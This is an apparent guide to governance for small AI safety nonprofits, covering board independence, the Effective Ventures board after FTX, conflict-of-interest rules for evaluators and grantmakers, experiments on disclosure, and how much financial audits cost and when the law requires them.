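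Effective Ventures was slow to replace its board members. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* explains that Beckstead left both boards in August 2023 because he was recused from so much business that he had too little to contribute. MacAskill had meant to stay until new trustees arrived, but he left before they did. *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* reports that recruitment had taken longer than expected and that he was also still recused from much of the board's business. *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (Gledhill, 2024) reports that McCauley and Zabel had both wanted to leave in early 2023 but stayed about a year longer.

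Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American board because she disagreed with the boards' strategy after the collapse. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* lists the four directors who then remained: Nicole Ross, Beckstead, and two new members, Eli Rose and the interim chief executive, Zach Robinson. Only Ross and Rose were in a position to review management's handling of the crisis, because Beckstead was recused on FTX and Robinson, who ran the staff, would have been judging himself.

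The Charity Commission concluded that the British trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets. It found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted that finding in its statement. The Commission also found weaknesses that predated the collapse. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, and neither trustees nor staff had formal training in recognising them. The two trustees' double roles made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity did not follow its financial procedures or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

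The charity has since strengthened its finance and legal teams, rewritten policies, and returned about $4.2 million in a settlement over the FTX money. Its board has also changed completely. The Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, its entry in the official register, lists three trustees: Quirk, Rose and Patrick Gruban, who joined in March 2024. All three joined the British board after the collapse, but that doesn't by itself make them outside directors, and Rose came from the American board. The governance code also suggests having more than three trustees. The annual report that Effective Ventures (2023) filed for the year of the collapse says that existing trustees choose new ones by vote, so a board can keep choosing people from its own circle unless it searches more widely.

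Outside directors probably wouldn't have detected the fraud, which FTX's professional investors also missed. But they would have given the charity more people who could deal with the consequences, and they might have asked earlier why new trustees didn't have to declare their ties to funders.

### Seats for funders

While Effective Ventures was still looking for trustees, Julia Wise and Ozzie Gooen published advice to boards as part of a 2023 project on reforms in effective altruism. They had spoken to board members and staff inside and outside the movement and found no consensus on which reforms should come first. They noted that current or former employees of Open Philanthropy made up a large part of both Effective Ventures boards.

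Funders elsewhere commonly sit on their grantees' boards. Wise and Gooen mention the Ford Foundation, which often has an employee on a grantee's board. Karnofsky suggests that major funders can make good directors because they may care enough about the mission to confront a chief executive who falls short. When he wrote that, he sat on Open Philanthropy's board and four others, so he knew the arrangement well but also had an interest in defending it. One commenter on *Bad Omens* similarly argued that a grantmaker who gives a group a large sum may want to help it improve, and that a board seat is a plausible way to do so. Another was unsure but thought that capture by a big donor was the worse danger.

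Wise and Gooen worry that directors and staff will speak less frankly with a funder in the room because they won't want to look bad. One advantage they see is that a funder who sits on the board can hear confidential legal advice that the group couldn't otherwise share with them. They think depending on a single funder is a bigger risk than giving a funder one board seat, because that funder can force out a leader by threatening to withdraw its money. In the online discussion of *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, a commenter disputed Karnofsky's view that only the board can hold a chief executive to account, arguing that large funders of small groups have enormous power and often investigate thoroughly.

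But a funder with that much power gains little from a vote, and the group gives up a board seat that could have gone to an outsider. The foundation that provides 60% of the example group's income can already get the chief executive's attention with an email, and a non-voting observer would give it most of the information it wants. The observer should leave the room when the board receives legal advice, meets without the chief executive, or discusses the funder.

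If the foundation insists on a vote, the group should limit it to one seat and treat the regranting fund as part of the same funder. Otherwise, two of the five votes could be tied to one donor's money. The other directors should meet regularly without the funder's employee, who should not chair the board. In England and Wales, a trustee appointed by a funder must still act only in the charity's interests, and the Charity Commission advises making sure the funder knows this.

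### Expertise, shared mission and independence

Karnofsky's main test for a director is whether that person will get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, this would serve the mission. He therefore wants people who care deeply about the mission and are willing to create conflict for its sake. Fame, fundraising ability and narrow expertise matter much less to him. A nonprofit can hire experts, though he makes an exception for expertise where the board needs its own view of a technical subject to judge the chief executive.

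That exception matters a great deal to a group that tests AI models, because directors who can't tell a good test from a bad one will struggle to judge someone whose job is to design them. The best argument for letting skill outweigh conflicts is that a capable director who declares her ties may be more useful than an unconnected one who can't follow the discussion. The Charity Commission accepts part of this argument, noting that trustees' connections can benefit a charity and are often part of the reason it asked them to join.

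The argument is stronger when the conflict affects less of the board's business, because the board loses a conflicted expert's knowledge whenever she steps out. C's shares affect decisions about one company, so she can still help with the rest of the research programme. A's employer has an interest in nearly everything the group does, and B's friendship affects every judgement of the chief executive. A group could reasonably keep C for her technical knowledge and look for outsiders to replace A and B.

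Directors must pursue the charity's purposes, but sharing its mission needn't mean accepting the chief executive's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much the group's work reduces it. If everyone on the board accepts that estimate, a lie told for the cause may seem reasonable to all of them. An interviewer can explore this by asking when the candidate would vote to dismiss a chief executive whose research was going well. Good answers might include when the chief executive had lied to a funder or punished someone who had raised a concern. Directors also need a plan for the days after such a vote. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days.

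The example group might look for one outside director who can read accounts and another who has managed or dismissed a senior executive. If it finds a third, someone with experience of employment disputes would be useful. At least one director, outside or not, should understand the research well enough to question it.

### Finding, paying and insuring outsiders

Research published by the Charity Commission in 2025 showed that more than half of charities relied on personal contacts to recruit trustees, and that 6% of trustees had applied through an advert. In a field as small as AI safety, recruiting through personal contacts is likely to bring in directors who share the existing board's friends, funders and assumptions. The Good Governance Steering Group recommends advertising vacancies and appointing on merit against objective criteria.

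Wise and Gooen found that groups wanted people from outside their usual circle, but that outsiders were less willing to give time to a board within the effective altruism movement. This may be partly because few groups had asked widely. One for the World, a charity that encourages regular giving, held an open search in 2023 and found more than 20 applicants who would have made good directors, including some it wouldn't have approached because it assumed they would refuse. Many of them may still have had ties to effective altruism. AI safety may also be harder to explain to strangers, so a group shouldn't count on a similar response.

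A search for the example group could go like this:

1. The board lists the skills it lacks and writes a role description that covers hours, length of term, pay and the right to speak to staff.
2. It advertises beyond AI safety, for example through accountants' and lawyers' professional bodies and general listings of board vacancies.
3. Two directors choose a shortlist. The chief executive may meet the finalists but has no vote, because, as Karnofsky argues, someone who controls the board's membership can't be properly accountable to it.
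4. Each finalist answers the questions behind the map of ties, talks privately to two members of staff, and sits in on a meeting.
5. The board votes, records its reasons, and keeps in touch with strong candidates it didn't choose.

The last step would have helped Effective Ventures, which had to search for trustees while handling a crisis.

Paying directors might widen the field of candidates. American nonprofits are allowed to do this, though few do. Wise and Gooen reported in 2023 that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had recently started paying its directors, and Gooen wanted more American groups to consider it. Reasonable board pay doesn't count against a director's independence under the IRS or California rules. On the strict test, the fee should be small enough that the director could lose it without much regret. The board should set the fee for the whole term and pay each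 outside director the same rate, so that nobody can use it as a reward. At an illustrative $100 an hour for 24 hours a year, three outside directors would cost $7,200, or 0.36% of the example group's income.

Charities in England and Wales generally can't pay trustees for serving on the board. According to the Charity Commission's *Paying a trustee for carrying out trustee duties* (2025), a charity should consider such pay only exceptionally and for a limited time. It also needs a clear power in its governing document or the Commission's authority. If a charity breaks the rules, the trustees may have to repay the money themselves. Charities can reimburse expenses such as travel. If a charity needs the Commission's permission to employ a trustee, for example as a salaried chief executive, the Commission will usually require that person to leave the board first, according to its *Employing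 a trustee or connected person*.

An outsider with savings and a professional reputation will probably ask about directors' and officers' insurance, which pays legal costs and some damages if someone sues directors over their decisions. Wise and Gooen think every board should have it. Premiums depend on a group's income, staff, location and past claims, so a group should get quotes from at least two brokers before it advertises the role. A $4,000 premium would be 0.2% of the example group's income. The group should check whether the policy covers claims by employees and whether it excludes disputes between directors, since an outside director may end up in one.

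### Running the board

A director's appointment letter should state when the term ends. Wise and Gooen favour set terms that the board can renew, because an end date gives everyone an occasion to ask whether the director still suits the role and makes it easier to part with someone who has lost interest. Under the governance code, a trustee should have a rigorous review before serving beyond nine years. The Charity Commission's *Trustee board* advises new charities to stagger the first terms so that the trustees don't all leave together. The example group could give its directors initial terms of one, two or three years and renew them for three. It should require written reasons for refusing a renewal, because otherwise the chief executive's friends could quietly drop an outsider who asks awkward questions.

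Induction normally covers the charity's purposes and the director's legal duties and possible liabilities. In a group whose leaders might overstate results, a new director also needs the grant agreements, the latest reports to funders, the accounts and the public part of the map. Meeting each of the eight staff alone for an hour would take one working day, and she would learn things that the board papers leave out.

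Wise and Gooen suggest at least two hours a month per director once a group has about five staff, and much more in a crisis. That is 24 hours a year, of which four two-hour meetings would use eight, leaving 16 for reading, talking to staff and appraising the chief executive. Boards also take up staff time. Wise and Gooen spoke to two organisations with about 40 staff; one estimated 20 hours a month and the other about six. One breakdown was 20 hours to prepare for each meeting, 10 for members joining and leaving, and three a year for conflict-of-interest and other paperwork. With four meetings a year, that comes to about 93 hours, which would cost the example group roughly $12,000 at its average cost per employee. A group of eight should need less time because it has less to report.

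Peppiatt, in *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board*, warns against assuming that more procedure means better oversight. Directors have limited time, and a board that adds a fifth yearly meeting to its usual four may just spread the same hours more thinly. If it does spend more time on oversight, it may have less for advice, fundraising and other work that helps the mission. He concludes that the best amount of governance is always below the maximum. This argument gives directors good reason to ignore most day-to-day decisions, but little reason to skip the few jobs that nobody else can do.

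Karnofsky says those jobs are to judge the chief executive, choose and review the board's own members, examine any agreement that would reduce the board's powers, and watch for risks that a new chief executive couldn't undo. His examples of matters serious enough for the board include a decision that makes collapse at least ten percentage points more likely, the lack of an audit, the transfer of a third of the organisation's assets to a body the board doesn't control, and a doubling or halving of the staff. He says his advice rests on experience, and he names no cases, but it is specific enough for a busy outsider to use.

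Directors need time together without the chief executive. Karnofsky advises putting a closed session on every agenda, because if the chair asks whether anyone wants one, the director who says yes seems to be making an accusation. The example group could reserve the last 20 minutes of each meeting for this. If nobody has a concern, the session ends early, and because it happens at every meeting, people outside the room can't take it as a sign that someone raised one.

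Directors also need information that hasn't passed through the chief executive. Karnofsky recommends naming one director as a staff liaison, who talks to employees regularly and offers them confidentiality on request. Wise and Gooen suggest interviews with junior staff, office hours and attendance at staff events. In the example group, the liaison should be an outside director. B would be a poor choice, since a junior researcher who knows he is friends with the chief executive will assume he could pass on anything she tells him.

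The board should formally appraise the chief executive once a year. In the format Karnofsky has seen most often, one director interviews the people who report to the chief executive, and perhaps others, then combines their comments with evidence of what the organisation achieved. He thinks this is useful but limited, because staff often hold back even when the director promises anonymity. The example group has only seven other employees, so the director can interview them all. But a distinctive phrase could identify the speaker, so the director should paraphrase comments and leave out details that only one person would know. One question should be whether anyone has asked the employee to describe a result as firmer than they believed it was.

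If the answers are worrying, the board should resolve its doubts about the chief executive rather than let a vague suspicion last for months. Karnofsky quotes a rule from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that directors who are unsure about their chief executive should agree that they are unsure, set a time limit, and decide what would settle the matter. The example group's board might allow 60 days, ask two outside directors to compare the last three grant reports with the underlying data, and write down beforehand which findings would lead to dismissal.

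## Writing conflict-of-interest rules where everyone knows everyone

Even a board with three outside directors will face decisions in which someone has a personal interest, and the staff will face more. Written rules settle in advance how to handle them. Harris and colleagues linked having such a policy to fewer thefts, but the usual template covers cases like a treasurer who wants to hire his brother's firm. In AI safety, the interest is more often a friendship, a romance or the hope of a job. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, points out that workplace policies weren't designed for a grantmaker whose whole social circle sees her as someone who can hand out money.

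### Four responses to a conflict

The mildest response is disclosure, which means that whoever makes a judgement tells the people relying on it about the tie. Disclosure is enough when the tie is weak or when those people can easily check the judgement themselves. If a researcher at the example group reviews code written by someone she met on a training course, a sentence in the review saying so is enough.

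Recusal works when a conflict comes up only occasionally and enough other people remain to decide. If a conflict comes up every week, the group should reassign the responsibility to someone else. A manager who is dating a member of his team can't leave the room whenever anyone mentions her work, so another person has to manage her. If an interest affects most of what someone does, that person has to give it up, for example by selling shares or resigning from a second post.

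Evaluators already apply rules like these to shares in AI companies. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), anyone with a financial interest in an organisation recuses themselves from evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the stricter condition that evaluators shouldn't hold any equity in the company they evaluate.

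Selling shares in an AI company can take years. Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses companies' safety practices. She writes that she sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work, and would have sold them sooner if OpenAI had offered more chances to do so. OpenAI didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. After that, a $100,000 rise in the shares' value would have left her $20,000 better off before tax, so the pledge reduced her financial motive but didn't remove it. A group should ask new staff about restrictions on selling their shares before it assigns them any evaluations.

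In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Dan Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and undergo outside audits. That July, critics pointed out that Hendrycks had equity in Gray Swan, a young company selling AI safety and security tools, and argued that he could profit from the bill. He announced on X that he would divest and continue to advise the company without pay, to make his motives clear. Divesting removed the financial conflict, though an unpaid adviser can still feel loyal to a company. Selling before critics raised the matter would probably have done more for public trust. A group that campaigns for laws could require its leaders to declare, and if necessary sell, any related shares before it takes a position on a bill.

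### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Many policies rely mainly on disclosure, because it takes little effort and lets people with conflicts keep contributing what they know. Experiments suggest it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Each received advice from another student who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. When advisers earned more for high estimates, the researchers told some estimators about this incentive but not others.

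Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 a jar on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. They also earned the least of the three groups, while their advisers earned the most.

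Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and they may feel that having given a fair warning makes exaggeration acceptable. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers also found more biased advice after disclosure in a task about house prices.

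Experts may not know how to use a disclosure either. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 1,480 manuscripts submitted to a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' conflict declarations gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

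Unlike students in a room, board members hear from the same chief executive for years and can learn how far to trust him. But familiarity also makes it awkward to show distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow advice after the adviser admitted a conflict, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A small group can easily adopt all three measures by having the chair announce the conflict, letting directors vote by secret ballot, and giving them a day to change their votes before the decision becomes final.

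*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reported that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one if they could. That is a good reason to publish conflicts even if readers can't correct for them. The effect is likely to be stronger for shares, which people can decline, than for old friendships.

Recusal avoids the problem in the coin experiment because the listener receives no biased advice to correct for. But the group also loses the knowledge of whoever steps out. To keep that knowledge, Wise suggests that conflicted grantmakers could share information and opinions without taking part in the final vote. American heart associations have a similar rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

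That compromise keeps the expertise but also allows the biased advice. It would be better to let the conflicted person supply facts that others can check. If Director C steps out of a decision about the company whose shares she owns, she could still explain in writing how a test works and which data would show whether it is reliable. She shouldn't say whether the group ought to publish the result. If the remaining directors can't follow her explanation, they can pay an unconnected researcher for a few hours' help.

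### Ties that standard templates leave out

Rules about personal ties need to be specific, because people tend to think their own friendships are harmless. The table lists responses the example group could adopt.

| Tie | Usual response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Current romantic or sexual partner | Step out of decisions about the partner's pay, job or grants | Move line management to someone else at once |
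| Housemate, landlord or tenant | Step out of decisions about that person's pay, job or grants | Reassign if one manages the other |
| Close friend | Step out of hiring, dismissal, complaints and grants; disclose elsewhere | Replace a director whose friend is the chief executive |
| Shares or options in an AI company | Stay off work on that company and its direct competitors | Sell, if such work is a large part of the job |
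| Hope of a job or grant | Stay off work on that employer or funder once talks begin or an application is planned | Keep the reassignment for a year after the talks end |

Policies are most alike on romance. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, requires managers to disclose a relationship with anyone in their reporting line within 48 hours of its start, and its rules also cover hiring, internships and grantmaking. Wise recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date anyone they have given a grant to until some time has passed and their roles have changed. This is meant to keep people from starting or staying in a relationship because of how it might affect their funding. The head of research at the example group should be able to stop seeing the grant officer without wondering how that would affect the group's $400,000.

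There is less agreement about friendship. Wise would have grantmakers disclose friends and housemates but would not require recusal. In *Request for feedback*, a discussion of a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a critic called the draft too lax and argued that a close friendship should require recusal. A friendship matters less when a grantmaker is one of several people scoring an application than when a director votes on whether a friend keeps his job. The draft also counted emotional debts, such as support an applicant had given a fund member during a bad time. People rarely think of these as interests, but they can make it painful to refuse someone.

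The usual lists of conflicts often omit hopes of a future job, which matter a great deal in a field where companies pay far more than nonprofits. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its checklist question on employment, which asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The checklist answer was no, although Bak-Coleman reports, citing the assessment's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

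Disclosing the talks was better than hiding them, and the talks don't show that the evaluator softened any findings. But readers can't work out how much to discount the findings, and METR could have avoided the question by moving the evaluator to other work. For past jobs, scientific journals already set time limits. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. A small group could ask for disclosure of jobs held in the past four years and keep former employees off evaluations of their old company for the first year after they leave.

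Individual recusal doesn't help when a tie affects nearly everyone. All eight people at the example group would like the foundation to renew its grant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether under the independence rules for financial auditors. But auditing is a large profession with many possible replacements, whereas few groups can evaluate frontier models. If no independent group has the skills, a reasonable substitute is to choose the least connected staff for each evaluation and ask an unconnected outsider to check their conclusions against the evidence.

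### The core clauses

The example group could put its rules on one page:

1. **What counts.** A conflict of interest is a private tie or interest that could sway your judgement, or reasonably seem to. Partners, relatives, housemates, close friends, debts and shares always count. So does any job, contract or grant that you have had in the past four years, are discussing, or plan to seek in the next year. Strong dislike counts too.
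2. **Who decides.** Tell one of the two keepers of the private file before you work on the matter, and before the group promises anything. The keepers choose the response. If they disagree, the stricter view applies. Nobody rules on their own tie.
3. **Stepping out.** Leave the room, don't vote, and don't discuss the matter with the people deciding it. You may answer their questions of fact in writing.
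4. **Minutes.** Record who stepped out, the kind of tie, what the others discussed and what they decided.
5. **Publication.** Publish this policy. State any remaining conflict in the report or grant announcement it affects. Sign no agreement that would prevent this.

The rules should cover staff as well as directors. The Charity Commission notes that largely the same principles apply to staff, except that staff are normally paid.

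Wise's list also includes past partners, people who run competing projects, and people the grantmaker has argued with a lot online, but no list will cover everything. For anything unlisted, Hobbs proposes a "pub test", which asks whether the customers of an average pub would find the arrangement legitimate or fishy. The test suits a close-knit field because the pub's customers don't know the people involved, so they can't be swayed by how nice those people are.

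GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, adopted one of the stricter rules for responding to conflicts while Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor. It asks staff and affiliates to recuse themselves when they have a moderate or strong conflict. Those with a strong conflict must also refrain from giving opinions or other input that could bias the decision. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its reports. This approach leaves more room for expertise, but it needs a decision-maker to judge what is possible, because the person who most wants to finish an evaluation may conclude that the conflict can't be mitigated.

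Labels such as "moderate" also need examples. Wise suggests calling housemates and coworkers moderate, and close family and current partners high. Under GovAI's rule, a housemate classed as moderate would have to step out, while Wise suggests that housemates need only disclose, so two groups could use the same label and treat the same people differently. Her advice came out of a 2023 reform project, which *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes as about two person-months of work with some 20 interviews. The advice is sensible and comes from people who know the field, but nobody has tested it.

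Large grantmakers put more weight on records. Under the Nuffield Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Related Parties policy* (2026), people at the British foundation update their declarations every year, and a manager keeps a central register that staff and trustees can review. The register helps colleagues notice a conflict that someone has forgotten. For private ties, Wise suggests letting grantmakers say only that they have a conflict and shouldn't be involved, with no further questions. This protects privacy but also gives them an easy way to avoid an unpleasant decision. With the two keepers, at least one person knows the reason.

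Timing matters as much as who decides, so the second clause applies before the group promises anything. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, issued a letter of intent for a $100,000 grant to a foundation linked to *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish news site. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had a brother who had contributed to the site. After the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported the offer in January 2023, the institute said that it had rejected the grant after further checks and paid nothing, and it denied that Tegmark's family stood to gain. Even if nobody stood to gain, the brother's connection could have made the applicant seem more trustworthy than it was, though the public record doesn't show whether it did. If someone without the tie had checked the applicant before the letter went out, the institute would not have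 made an offer it later had to explain.

The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) of BIS, a British space charity, offers a useful model for minutes, which record the nature and extent of the conflict, an outline of the discussion and the actions taken to manage the conflict. For a private tie, the example group could write "close personal tie" and leave the details in the keepers' file. The outline should include the reasons for the decision, so that a later reader can judge whether those reasons would have convinced someone without the tie.

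Publishing the policy lets outsiders notice when a group breaks it. In *Make CoI Policies Public*, the blogger jefftk found that Rethink Priorities and the EA Foundation had written policies but shared them only on request. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's government department ISED, lists potential conflicts among the minimum that evaluators should report with their results.

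Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, shows why the last clause covers contracts. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had funded the work. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Readers of the o3 score had no way to take any of this into account.

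By the time Epoch published, it could not disclose its tie to OpenAI without breaking its contract. It should have insisted on disclosure before it signed, when it could still refuse the money. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now lists OpenAI's role in developing FrontierMath and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. It also says there that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A group's own investments can create a conflict for everyone who works there, so the example group should include its reserves when it applies the first clause.

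### When three of five directors must step out

Strict rules can leave a small board unable to decide anything. Suppose the chief executive of the example group proposes giving $100,000 to a new nonprofit that trains evaluators. The nonprofit's founder used to share a house with him and Director B, and both are still close to her. Director A recommended the founder's first grant at the foundation and wants the project to succeed. A, B and the chief executive step out, which leaves C and E, as in the case of the overstated result. The bylaws require a quorum of three directors for a valid decision and don't count anyone who has stepped out, so C and E can't hold a valid vote.

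How often three or more of the five directors have to step out of a decision depends on how many ties they have. If each director has a conflict in 10% of decisions, and the conflicts are independent, this happens in fewer than 1% of decisions. If each has a conflict in 30%, it happens in about 16%. Conflicts in a close circle are seldom independent, since one applicant can be a friend of half the board. If all five directors always had their conflicts at the same time, the 16% would rise to 30%.

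Inviting a conflicted director back to reach a quorum defeats the purpose of the rule. Some bylaws count conflicted directors towards the quorum even though they can't vote. That may make the decision valid, but it can keep a friend of the applicant in the room while two people discuss her. The board could also lower the quorum to two for decisions that involve conflicts. This is reasonable for small sums, but two people can deadlock, and C would have a lot of influence if E knew little about the subject.

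For larger decisions, a panel of outsiders works better, provided the board names it before anyone needs it. If the chief executive chose the panel after proposing the grant, he could choose people likely to agree with him. The example group could set it up in this way:

1. Once a year, the full board names three panel members and one reserve. None has a tie to the group, its leaders or its main funder that would disqualify an outside director. One should understand AI research, and another should have experience of giving grants.
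2. The board passes a standing resolution that sends a grant to the panel whenever recusals leave fewer than three directors.
3. When a case arises, the panel members answer the same questions about ties to the applicant. The reserve replaces anyone with a conflict.
4. C and E send the panel the proposal and their own views. A, B and the chief executive may only answer written questions of fact, and the panel keeps their answers.
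5. The panel decides by majority and gives written reasons, which go into the board's minutes.

If each of the three members spent three hours on the case at an illustrative $100 an hour, the panel would cost $900, or 0.9% of the grant. Members could come from universities, foundations in other fields or the boards of unrelated charities. Swapping panel members with another AI safety group would be cheaper, but each group would have a reason to judge the other leniently.

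A lawyer should check the resolution, because the law limits what a board can delegate. A board can often let outsiders decide on an ordinary grant if it keeps ultimate control, but the directors usually have to make decisions such as removing a director themselves. For those decisions, the group could keep two board seats vacant and ask two panel members to agree in advance to fill them at short notice. The full board should settle the terms of their appointment at the start of the year, because the directors who would have to recuse themselves in a crisis might otherwise refuse to appoint them.

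## Arranging a financial audit that leaders and main funders do not control

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on people reporting their own ties, but spending leaves records that an outsider can check more directly. Accountants sell three levels of service: a compilation, a review and a full audit. The accountant does far less work in a compilation or a review than in a full audit, though people can easily call all three "the audit".

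### Compilations, reviews and audits

In a compilation, an accountant arranges the group's own figures into standard financial statements. The accountant verifies nothing and gives no opinion on whether the statements follow accounting rules, as the accounting firm PBMares explains. A reviewer goes further by comparing the figures with each other and with earlier years, and by asking managers about anything odd, but doesn't test the group's controls. *Nonprofit Audits & Reviews* tells clients that reviewers will mention obvious red flags but won't look for errors. An auditor tests the controls, traces a sample of entries back to invoices and bank records, and signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair.

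If the chief executive of the example group charged $45,000 of family holidays to research travel, an accountant doing a compilation would include them in the travel total. A reviewer might ask why travel spending had doubled, and might accept that the team had gone to more conferences. An auditor who sampled one of the hotel bills would probably notice. But auditors look for material errors, meaning errors big enough to affect a reader's judgement. If the limit were, for example, 2% of spending, or $40,000, an auditor could miss $20,000 of holidays and still have done the job properly.

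According to the National Council of Nonprofits' *Why a nonprofit might conduct an audit*, an American nonprofit with more than $1 million in revenue generally pays $10,000 to $20,000 for an audit, and a smaller one may still pay thousands. The *Nonprofit audit preparation guide* from Holdings, a company that sells services to nonprofits, gives ranges of $2,000 to $5,000 for a compilation, $4,000 to $10,000 for a review and $5,000 to $25,000 for an audit. The table uses those ranges to estimate prices for charities of three sizes, and the estimates for the largest are the least certain.

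| Annual income | Compilation | Review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,000–3,000 | $4,000–5,000 | $5,000–10,000 |
| $2 million | $3,000–5,000 | $5,000–10,000 | $10,000–20,000 |
| $10 million | $5,000 or more | $10,000 or more | $20,000 or more |

A $15,000 audit would cost the example group 0.75% of its income. Its staff would also have to find documents and answer questions, which would add about $5,000 if it took 40 hours at the group's average cost per employee. Tidy records reduce both costs, because the auditor charges for sorting out messy ones.

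British prices are lower. DCMS, the government department responsible for charity law, estimated in its *Review of Financial Thresholds in Charity Legislation* that an audit costs £9,600 for a charity with an income of £1 million to £2 million. Smaller charities can have an independent examination, a lighter check than an audit, which DCMS priced at £3,300 from a qualified accountant and £700 from anyone else competent to do it. The £3,300 is a 2015 estimate adjusted for inflation, so a real quote could be quite different.

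### When the law requires one

American federal law requires a "single audit", which covers compliance with grant rules as well as finances, only from organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal awards in a year. GrantPipe's *New York CHAR500 filing guide* gives this threshold, but some guides, including one from the software company VComply, still give the old figure of $750,000. A single audit costs $10,000 to $40,000, according to Holdings. Few small AI safety groups will need one unless they win a large government grant.

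States and other countries set their own thresholds, mostly by income:

| Jurisdiction | Full audit | Lighter check |
|---|---|---|
| California | Gross revenue of $2 million or more | None required |
| New York | Revenue above $1 million | Review from $250,000 to $1 million |
| England and Wales | Income above £1.5 million, or assets above £5 million with income above £500,000 | Independent examination above £40,000, by a qualified examiner above £500,000 |
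| Scotland | Income of £1 million or more, or assets above £3.26 million | Independent examination |

The California threshold given by VComply applies to certain charities and excludes some government money. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 172-B* sets out the New York rules, which cover charities registered with the state's attorney general. These can include groups based elsewhere that ask New Yorkers for donations. After reading a charity's financial review, the attorney general can order a full audit, which the charity must file within 120 days.

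A 2025 government guide, *Changes to charity accounting and reporting*, announced new thresholds for England and Wales. They apply to accounting periods ending on or after 30 September 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Timing of charity financial threshold changes in England and Wales confirmed*). The old income threshold for an audit was £1 million. The government expects that about 2,000 charities will no longer be required to have an audit, according to *New financial thresholds effective 30 September 2026* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

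A $500,000 charity would therefore need a review in New York, an independent examination in England and no outside check in California. The example group, at exactly $2 million, would need an audit in both American states. In England, it would be so close to the audit threshold that the exchange rate could determine whether it needed one. A $10 million charity would need an audit in all four places. Grant agreements can require an audit even where the law does not, so a group should read them before choosing a cheaper check.

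An English group with an income of £1.4 million can now replace its audit with an examination and save about £6,300 a year. An earlier UK government *Charity Audit Threshold Impact Assessment* found no evidence that switching increases the risk of fraud, but this doesn't prove that the risk is unchanged. A group whose leaders control most of its payments has good reason to keep the audit. It should also book early, because the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Review of Financial Thresholds in Charity Legislation* (2026) reports that the British audit market has too little capacity.

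### What a clean audit leaves out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which lost money to theft in 2009 under its earlier name, now has its accounts audited. In MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, the auditor concludes that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the institute's finances under American accounting rules. This is useful to know about a nonprofit, but the audit does not assess the quality of MIRI's research or how well it treats its staff.

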